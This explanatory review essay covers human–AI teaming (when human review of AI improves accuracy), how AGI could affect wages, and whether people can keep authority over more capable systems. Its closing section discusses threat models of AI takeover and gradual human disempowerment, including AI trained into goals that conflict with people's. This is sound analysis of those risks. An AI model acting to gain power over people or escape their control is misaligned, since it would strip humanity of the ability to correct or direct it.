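Evolution refined the brain for seeing, moving and surviving over more than a billion years, but abstract thought is probably less than 100,000 years old. So people recognise a friend in a photograph without effort but struggle to multiply two six-digit numbers, while for a long time the reverse was true of computers. People also have little working memory, and psychologists have described more than 200 biases in human judgement. Korteling and colleagues conclude that engineers should build AI to fill these gaps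 rather than copy human thinking. A team of people and AI can catch more mistakes if its members make different ones.

For the same reason, they doubt that there will be a meaningful moment of parity between AI and people. AI's abilities develop at different rates, and computers passed people at arithmetic decades ago. By the time AI matches people at what they do best, it will already be far better at much else, so the first machine that can do everything a person can would already be more capable than that person.

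Their list of human strengths has aged less well. In March 2021 they expected AI to have trouble interpreting human language in the near future, but OpenAI released ChatGPT 20 months later. Any division of labour based on present strengths has to change as AI improves.

*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer version of the idea. It uses "complementarity" to describe when a team of people and AI does better than either alone. In this framework, AI retrieves past decisions, monitors streams of data without tiring and flags inconsistencies. People interpret unusual cases, choose between competing values and approve important decisions. At a bank, for example, AI could score every loan application while loan officers decide the borderline ones and explain the decisions to customers.

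Gonzalez and colleagues expect the largest gains on complex, uncertain tasks where people and AI make different errors, such as medical diagnosis. They divide the work partly by who is more accurate, and that part of the division may not last. They also give people responsibility for goals and consequences, regardless of who is more accurate.

### When checking an AI improves its answers

In the most common arrangement, an AI proposes an answer and a person checks it. Suppose the AI is right with probability a. The reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but wrongly overrides a share f of its right answers. After review, the share of right answers is

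a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

The first term counts the right answers that survive the review, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer fixes. Review helps only if she fixes more answers than she spoils, which means that (1 − a)c must be greater than af. Rearranging gives

a < c/(c + f).

If she corrects 40% of the errors and spoils 10% of the right answers, the limit is 0.4/0.5 = 80%. The last column of the table shows how many right answers she could spoil before her review did more harm than good, if she still corrected 40% of the errors.

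| AI alone | After review | Right answers she could spoil without net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 40% |
| 70% | 75% | 17% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 89.5% | 0.4% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. She makes the result worse in the last two because she has few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. With a 99% accurate system, she would lower accuracy if she spoiled more than about one right answer in 250.

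Complementarity also requires the team to beat the person working alone. A reviewer who would get 78% right by herself does worse with the 70% system, because reviewing its answers gets her only to 75%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a more general model, in which a team outperforms both the person and the AI only while the AI is good enough to help the person but not good enough to do better without her. The more the person's knowledge overlaps with the AI's, the narrower this range of AI ability is.

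Both c and f will also change as AI improves. A better AI's errors are probably harder to spot, which lowers c, but people who learn that a system is reliable may also override it less often, which lowers f. The limit also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If letting an AI error through is ten times as bad as spoiling a right answer, the limit in the example rises from 80% to about 98%. Having the reviewer check a 95% accurate system would then make sense, even though she lowers its accuracy.

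The faster AI improves, the sooner human review stops helping. If an AI starts at 70% accuracy and its error rate halves every year, it passes the 80% limit after about seven months. If its error rate halves every ten years, that takes about six years. A more careful reviewer, who corrects 60% of errors and spoils only 2% of right answers, has a limit of 97%. She would remain useful for about three years in the fast case and 32 years in the slow one. Training people to review AI well is therefore useful for much longer if progress is slow.

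### What hundreds of experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse by 0.54.

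In one of these experiments, Cabrera and colleagues gave people an AI that was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. At classifying images of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. By the formula, the bird group must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, while the hotel group must have changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. The AI was equally accurate at both tasks, so the outcome depended on how well people could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

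Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. The same team therefore built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents find new experiments on generative AI and update the results automatically. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Among the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The margins of error overlap with those from 2024, so the loss may not have grown.

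The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 by hand at each stage. But the two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely different experiments. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task. This supports Korteling and colleagues, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

"The better of the two" is a demanding standard, because an employer may not know in advance which is better. The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Combinations did somewhat better in studies that gave this feedback. Explanations from the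 AI were associated with gains when participants also got feedback and with losses when they didn't. These are comparisons between studies, so they do not prove that feedback caused the gains, but practice would plausibly raise c and lower f.

Practice can also make the AI's help unnecessary. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked facts without AI improved from 75.1% to 82.7% between two rounds of experiments, after which AI assistance no longer benefited them. But dividing the cases still helped, with accuracy reaching 90.3%, higher than either achieved alone, when the AI handled the cases it was confident about and people judged the rest.

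### Doctors who ignore good advice and follow bad advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only the usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Later trials found that AI helped doctors more, but did not show that doctors using AI did better than the AI alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested AI as a source of either a first or a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both arrangements led to better diagnoses than the usual resources, but doctors working with the AI did not do clearly better than the AI alone.

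In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American doctors to write treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Doctors did better when they could use GPT-5.4, but still worse than leading models alone. Those who used it averaged fewer than two exchanges per case and left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's. So the doctors knew things the AI had missed, but they lost more by leaving out its good advice.

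Radiologists have made a similar mistake. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

People also accept bad advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

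These figures give direct estimates of c and f. The least experienced group corrected 20% of the errors and spoilt 20% of the right answers, so their limit is about 50%. The most experienced group's limit is about 72%. The suggestions were right in 70% of the test cases, so experienced readers barely improved on them and inexperienced readers made the results worse. The limits may differ in a clinic, because real systems are wrong less often than these suggestions were and no patient's health depended on the answers in the test.

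Doctors and AI have worked together more successfully on narrower tasks. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the standard two readings. Their reading workload also fell by 44%. Sánchez suggests that such help works because a doctor can quickly inspect a spot the software marked, whereas checking a whole diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. The trial did not test AI alone, so its results don't show whether the radiologists were adding accuracy beyond what AI would have achieved without them.

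AI may help doctors do better on written cases without making their patients healthier. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) found that nine primary care doctors followed medical guidelines in 50.5% of written cases on their own and 70.0% after seeing an AI's recommendations. But they also cite a trial in real clinics where an AI tool improved treatment plans without significantly reducing treatment failures over the next 14 days.

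### Forecasters with AI

Forecasting is a useful test because events eventually show who was right. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

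People might still improve AI's forecasts even if AI has caught up with them. Ming (2026) tested this in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, using 30 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 25.

| Forecaster | People | Average score |
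|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |

The people who used AI to check an existing guess would have done better by saying 50% every time. Those who reasoned with it scored 3.8 (lower is better), beating even the best single model, which scored 4.6. The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, only slightly better than people without it and much worse than the AI alone. Ming sorted them into groups afterwards, and two of the groups had only nine members. People who were already better forecasters may have used the AI differently, so the results don't show that anyone could get the same score by copying their method.

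Another way to combine forecasts is to average them, so that nobody has to decide whom to believe. Suppose an AI's typical error is 1 unit, a person's is 1.5 units, and their errors are unrelated. The typical error of the average is

√(1² + 1.5²)/2 ≈ 0.9,

which is better than the AI alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to about 1.1, and the person makes the forecast worse. A weaker forecaster can therefore improve a stronger one, but only if their mistakes are different enough. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an experiment by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of people and language models beat groups made up of only one or the other.

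Averaging can thus keep people useful after their AI has become more accurate than they are, but not indefinitely. Once the person's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the AI's, a simple average is less accurate than the AI alone, even if their errors are unrelated. Giving the person less weight avoids this but also reduces her contribution. A second AI might also supply the different mistakes that make averaging useful. In the medical cases that Wu and colleagues used, combinations of models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own work, provided that a strong model made the final decision.

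### How chess teams lost their edge

After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. They used ordinary computers and beat grandmasters who also had computers. Neither was a particularly strong player, and Kasparov credited their win to their skill at managing the machines.

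The teams' advantage over programs alone lasted for perhaps 15 or 20 years after Deep Blue, fading during the 2010s as chess programs improved. Programs now play so well that a person who overrides one is far more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. In correspondence chess, where players can take days over a move and are usually allowed to consult programs, top-level games now nearly always end in draws.

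Other work may not follow the same course as chess. A chess program has the full position and a fixed goal, but a doctor may learn something from a patient that nobody has entered into the computer. People can keep making the results more accurate as long as they have relevant information that the AI lacks. That advantage shrinks if the AI can read the same records and question the patient itself.

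### Losing the ability to check

Reviewing an AI's work may also weaken the reviewer's own skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask them to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they rarely use. The failures they must then handle are unusual and require the most skill.

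Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated plant have usually learned by running it by hand. Their successors will not have that experience. A company's staff could therefore supervise AI well for years before the company discovers that it has no way to train their replacements. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

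The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible growths on the screen. As Sánchez recounts, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the software arrived. They counted only procedures done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before the software arrived and 22.4% after. Each period lasted only three months, and the patients may have differed, so the software may not have caused the whole fall.

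A Norwegian trial found no clear lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used such software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear change in either group between the first and last periods.

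The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. People may become less watchful while they can usually rely on help, then recover when it is gone. But the less experienced Norwegians had also gained about 17 months of practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Neither study shows what happens to doctors who train with AI from the start, which worried Bainbridge more.

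Even a modest loss of skill affects whether review is worthwhile. If the reviewer in the earlier example corrected 30% of errors instead of 40%, her limit would fall from 80% to 75%. Korteling and colleagues want people to keep enough skill to take over when a machine fails. Regular practice without AI would help, but once the AI is better, practising on real patients means giving some of them worse care. Practising on simulators and old cases with known outcomes would avoid this.

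### What people can do when they add no accuracy

An accurate answer can still serve the wrong goal. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a bakery where AI made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales also fell. Someone had to decide how much waste was acceptable to keep the shelves full. In medicine, Bergamaschi and colleagues cite research in which language models recommended more tests and referrals than the treating doctors did, which would have raised costs substantially. How much to spend on a small chance of finding a disease is partly a question of values, so even an AI with perfect medical knowledge would not settle it.

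Gonzalez and colleagues also want people to define what counts as fair and to answer for important decisions, because an AI cannot bear responsibility. This is reasonable, but making someone responsible means little if they cannot judge the AI's answer. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. Making her responsible for every case gives her a reason to protect herself, which may not be best for the patient.

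People could instead take responsibility for the system as a whole by choosing it, deciding where to use it and comparing its answers with what later happened. Such audits can reveal faults that are hard to see in single cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors who saw one alert at a time had not recognised how poorly it performed. Auditors also don't override individual decisions, so unlike people reviewing each case, they don't replace right answers with wrong ones.

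Some people will also want a person to do the work even when a machine would do it better. Chess fans still watch grandmasters who would lose to a program on a phone, and many patients would rather hear bad news from a doctor. How many jobs these preferences could support, and at what wages, is a separate question. So is whether people could keep the final say over systems much more capable than they are. AI may eventually be better at auditing and choosing goals too. People would then need a different reason to keep doing these tasks themselves, such as the right to decide matters that affect their own lives.

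## What happens to human work and wages if machines can do every job

An employer may want to hire someone who is worse than a machine at every task, because the machine may be more valuable doing other work. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is the best-known reason to think that people will keep their jobs however capable AI becomes. It guarantees that people can gain by trading with the owners of better machines, but not that they will earn enough to live on.

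### From a $200 appointment to a $2 wage

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith imagines an amount of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so it makes sense to hire the person, even though the AI is five times as productive as a doctor.

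The human doctor keeps her job in this example because computing power is scarce. Replacing her for an hour would use a fifth of the computing power, and that fifth could earn $400 elsewhere. She produces $200, so replacing her would lose money. Now suppose chips become so plentiful that the full amount of computing power could earn only $10 in its best remaining use. The fifth needed to replace her would then cost $2. She is still better at medicine relative to engineering than the AI is, but any clinic that paid her more than $2 an hour could save money by replacing her. Competition would hold her wage near $2 an hour, or $80 for a 40-hour week.

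Korinek (2024) makes the same point about horses in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines at something, but engines destroyed most of the economic value of horses.

Smith replies that AI will never be plentiful enough for this to matter, because a richer society will find more uses for it and bid up its price. But wages depend on the value of the last unit of computing power, which can fall even as the total value of computing rises. Smith's claim is also weaker than his title suggests, since he thinks only that well-paid work for everyone is possible if something limits AI without limiting people. The cost of chip factories might limit AI in this way, since it doubles about every four years. Shortages of energy and land would limit people too, because AI's owners could outbid them for both. He therefore favours legal limits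 on how much energy and land data centres can use.

Wages could even fall below what a person needs to survive. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett treats AGI as a huge addition to the labour supply. Output in his model is

T × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ,

where T is technology, L is labour (including AI), K is equipment and buildings, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1. If a is 0.6 and AI makes L ten times as large before anyone can build more factories or roads, wages fall by 60%. If equipment keeps pace with labour and only land is fixed, with c at 0.1, wages fall by just 7% each time labour and equipment double. Modest improvements in technology would outweigh that.

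Barnett estimates a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. He argues that technology must eventually stop improving, since even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. This argument is convincing for the distant future but has little bearing on this century, so his 20-year forecast depends on AI multiplying much faster than the equipment it works with. Even if wages fell below subsistence, people could live on dividends or government payments.

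### Work that growth depends on

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends the logic of the $2 wage to a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that a finite amount of computing can replace any kind of human work, including physical and social work, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. His results depend on both assumptions.

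He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with producing food and energy, doing science or keeping order. "Supplementary" work, such as literature, hospitality and judging court cases, can stay fixed while everything else grows. If some bottleneck work required people, it would hold back the rest of the economy, and its value would rise until it was worth automating. So machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. People may still do it alongside them, or keep some supplementary work to themselves.

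In either case, a person's wage is at most

p × C,

where C is the computing power needed to replace her at her most demanding task and p is what one more unit of computing adds to output. Supplementary work is no escape, because if it paid more than this, employers would automate it too. In the long run p settles at a constant, so wages stop growing while output rises with computing power.

Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero. It cannot exceed H/(Q + H), where Q is the economy's computing power and H is the amount needed to replace all human workers. Once Q is 100 times H, labour's share is at most 1%, compared with about 60% in the United States today.

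Workers could still earn a good income from a tiny share of a huge economy. If AGI also does science, better technology raises the value of each hour of human work. Suppose computing power grows by 10% a year and technology improves by 5% a year as a result. Under Restrepo's formulas, wages then grow by 5% a year and output by 15%, so workers get steadily richer but fall further behind the owners of computing power.

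Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot lose from AGI. They could always set up a zone without it and earn what they earned before, so in an efficient economy their total wages must be at least that high. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call this "much less assured" in *Discussion*. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation at all, so the argument doesn't show that workers would gain relative to today. The zone would also have to compete with the AI economy for land, energy and minerals. Restrepo answers that the total of wages and returns to land would still rise, but a worker who owns no land could be worse off.

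### A race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change as machines become able to do harder tasks, meaning tasks that take a machine more computing. In their model, the outcome depends on whether there is a hardest task. If there is, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there are always harder tasks left, wages can rise forever, provided that automation is not too fast.

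Wages can collapse even before machines can do everything. In Korinek and Suh's model, people and machines are equally productive at automated tasks, and the economy needs all tasks in balance. If machines can do 90% of tasks, keeping that balance takes nine units of machinery for every unit of labour. With less machinery, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, so they earn only what it would cost to have a machine do the work. Competition then pulls everyone else's pay down to the same level. The model starts with machines doing 61% of tasks and 4.6 units of machinery per unit of labour. If nobody built more machinery, wages would fall to this level, about 36% of the starting wage, once machines could do 82% of tasks.

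| Scenario | Tasks machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share left to people falls by 1% a year | Rise by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All of them by year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in five years | All of them by year 5 | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many soon, but hard ones always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

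If there is no hardest task, some automation helps workers by making the economy more productive. With these parameters, wages grow fastest when the share of tasks left to people halves about every eight years. If it halves more often than about every four years, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they show that the same technology could raise or lower wages depending on how fast it arrives.

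In one extension of the model, a tenth of income goes to something in fixed supply, such as minerals, and wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. In another, AI also speeds up research, and wages can rise explosively. The model does not combine the two extensions, so it cannot show which effect would be stronger.

### The slowest steps

Economists who stress "weak links" expect people to remain valuable for much longer. They argue that output depends on many different tasks, and the slowest ones hold back the rest. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who observes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive.

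Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how little a partial breakthrough might achieve. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, output would grow by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. They use σ = 0.3. Unlimited automation of cognitive work that makes up a third of the economy would then raise output by only 18%. Even at 95% of the economy, output would rise less than fourfold.

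When they simulate the future from the history of American business, income per person in 2060 is just 13% above its old trend. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Both simulations depend on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks industries had automated in each period, which the pair call a "heroic measurement".

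Long-run wages depend on whether machines can eventually do every task. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, everything else becomes so cheap that nearly all income eventually goes to the people who do that 3%. If machines can do everything, labour's share of income falls to zero. In the slower simulation, these two outcomes look the same for the next 75 years. Weak links, the tasks machines cannot yet do, are therefore a reason to expect the change to take a long time, but they do not protect wages once machines can do every job.

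The same logic applies within an occupation, where automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Reading scans is only part of their job. But Jones expects Uber drivers' pay to fall, because AI can take over their whole job.

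People could also keep some jobs because customers want a person to do them. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests and judges. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, suggests that a "relational sector" could be among the things that stay scarce. If output grew tenfold and people spent a tenth of it on such work, that spending would equal all of today's output, which is well above today's total wages.

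Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers would survive if patients could have a tireless AI therapist that knows them perfectly. Thompson and colleagues answer that no amount of computing could replace athletes, because human struggle is part of what fans pay for. Their argument is persuasive for sport, but a few stars earn most of the money there. Most people's wages would depend on how much ordinary customers would pay for a human teacher or nurse when a better machine costs almost nothing.

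### Extending people or sharing the proceeds

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks developers should aim for AI that extends what people can do. In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, he warned that workers who are easy to replace lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson also call for "pro-worker" AI that gives people new tasks and expertise. They want governments to tax labour and equipment more equally, so employers have less reason to automate just to save tax.

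Brynjolfsson's best-known evidence comes from more than 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom received suggestions from an AI assistant. Legge (2025) reports that the assistant helped them resolve 14% more problems an hour, with a 34% gain among the least experienced and least skilled. But an employer with a fixed number of problems to resolve would need 12% fewer hours of work. The assistant had also learned from millions of transcripts, which could help train a system that handles customers alone, so a tool that helps workers could come to replace them as it improves.

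Once AI can do a whole job, keeping people in it means giving up output. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth in their 20-year scenario. The government does nothing for the first 14 years, then holds automation back. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could have had.

Korinek therefore proposes accepting replacement and giving workers a "small sliver" of the growing output. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the earnings. But the sliver may not be small at first. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, raising wages from the floor to their starting level would cost 42% of the economy's starting output. Once output had grown tenfold, it would cost about 4% of output. Growing tenfold would take around 13 years at the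 18% annual rate the model eventually reaches, and workers would need the money most at the beginning.

Sharing also requires the owners of AI to keep paying people they no longer need, and Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners' wealth could give them overwhelming political power. Payments would not replace the sense of being needed either. Restrepo's title refers to this loss: if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI nobody would miss them.

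Tools that extend what people can do make sense while people still do part of the job better. If machines come to do all of it better, holding them back gets more expensive every year. Governments would then do better to share the proceeds, and they would need a way to do so before wages fell.

### What the labour data show

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers normally lay off or discharge each month. The bank also estimates that construction linked to data centres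 employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend implied.

The layoff count is a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. Companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out firms that stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a Wall Street Journal survey in which prominent economists split almost evenly on whether AI is already reducing employment. Jason Furman called the overall effect "small to zero", while Autor expects effects within five to ten years. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* treats early findings as "weak signals", because lasting effects would probably take years to appear in the data.

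There is no sign yet of mass unemployment, but that is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. In Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, wages collapse only about two years before machines can do everything. Slow adoption could also hide a change in what AI can do, as the Remote Labor Index suggests. Falling pay in occupations where AI can do every task would be more useful evidence, especially if displaced workers could not find similar pay elsewhere. Tawil (2026) argues in *The AI Labor Debate* that the case for starting to act does not depend on knowing which forecast is right.

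### Five years or fifty

If a career lasts 45 years, about 2% of workers retire each year. An occupation could disappear over fifty years without anyone losing a job, as long as employers stopped hiring and students had enough warning to choose other work. If it disappeared over five years, only about 11% of its workers would retire in that time, and the rest would have to retrain or lose their income.

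Retraining is difficult when the jobs open to people keep changing. Training a doctor takes more than a decade in the United States, longer than the entire five-year scenario. Smith worries that medicine could pass from people to AI and back within ten years as the price of computing changed, and that medical schools would have declined by the time human doctors were needed again.

A slow transition also gives people time to acquire a share of the machines. If a household saves 10% of a steady wage and earns 5% a year after inflation, then after 50 years it has 21 years' wages, enough for the returns alone to replace the wage. After 5 years, it has about half a year's wages. Many families cannot save that much, but a public fund that invested on everyone's behalf would benefit from extra time in the same way.

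How wages change also depends on what delays automation. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is scarce, employers automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but the algorithms aren't good enough yet, each discovery can automate a task suddenly. Someone whose skills are useful for only one remaining task could earn a high wage right up until a machine can do that task.

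High costs could slow the transition even after AI can do the work. Thompson and colleagues cite research on computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Some of their other evidence for delay, such as AI's low scores on the second ARC-AGI test, is out of date.

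## Whether people can stay in charge of systems more capable than they are

Any plan to share the income from AI depends on somebody having the authority to make AI's owners, and the AI systems themselves, comply. This makes authority the hardest part of the balance. People canLater correct mistakes such as handing the wrong tasks to machines or setting a tax too low, but only while they still have that authority, and if they give it away by mistake, they may be unable to regain it.

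*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, with no realistic way to regain it. People might still be numerous and prosperous. Parliaments could still meet and ministers could still sign laws, but without affecting what happened.

### Russell's gorillas

The best-known comparison comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* (2019) uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people can keep their autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide about logging, hunting and national parks. Hardly anyone wants gorillas to die out,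 but they are endangered mostly because people wanted something else, such as land or meat.

The comparison is right that a species dependent on another may live well but can do little to ensure that it does. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 because people chose to protect them, and people could decide to stop protecting them.

But the comparison with gorillas fails in several ways. People build AI systems and can train and test them before release, while gorillas had no such control over how people developed. People also use AI's abilities for their own purposes every day, which gorillas cannot do with human abilities. Evolution gave both gorillas and people a drive to survive and reproduce, which is why they compete for land. AI did not inherit this drive, though training could still give it goals that conflict with people's. The fate of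 gorillas is therefore a good illustration of what losing control would mean, but very weak evidence of how likely it is.

The kind of power AI gains also matters. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks under what conditions AI gaining power would cause humanity to lose it, and draws on a distinction between "power to" and "power over". An AI that learns to cure a disease gains power to do something, and its patients lose nothing. It has power over them only if it can get its way against their wishes. So more capable AI could leave people more powerful than before, unless the two sides want incompatible things or people come to depend on AI for everything they do.

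### Losing control without a takeover

Russell's comparison suggests a contest between two species. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any contest. Its premise is that states, markets and cultures serve people partly because they cannot run without them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a set of beliefs needs living, functioning people to spread it.

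AI then starts to make these contributions better or more cheaply than people do, one after another. A company that keeps people in jobs that machines do better falls behind its competitors, and so does a country. Each handover makes sense to whoever decides on it, but it also makes people a little less necessary, which weakens the pressure to serve them. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens feel represented.

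Losses in one area then make it harder to resist losses in another. Citizens without wages have less money for politics, while AI gives the state new ways to influence their beliefs and makes it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction, because eventually nothing would force institutions to leave people the land, energy and food they need.

This could happen without any AI seizing power, even if every system did what its designers intended. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that making individual systems obedient would not be enough. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

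The historical part of the argument is plausible but incomplete. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies and economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. But Norway has remained democratic since it found oil in 1969, and pensioners have great political influence in many countries, though few of them work. Being needed may matter more for winning rights than for keeping them. These cases are only mildly reassuring because Norway still needs its workers, and the pensioners' children still staff the army and the police.

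The process might also begin before AI can replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, points out that workers will probably first compete with other people who use AI assistants. If those people win because they are faster, but their work reflects their assistants' values more than human ones, important work would drift away from human values while people still appeared to be doing it.

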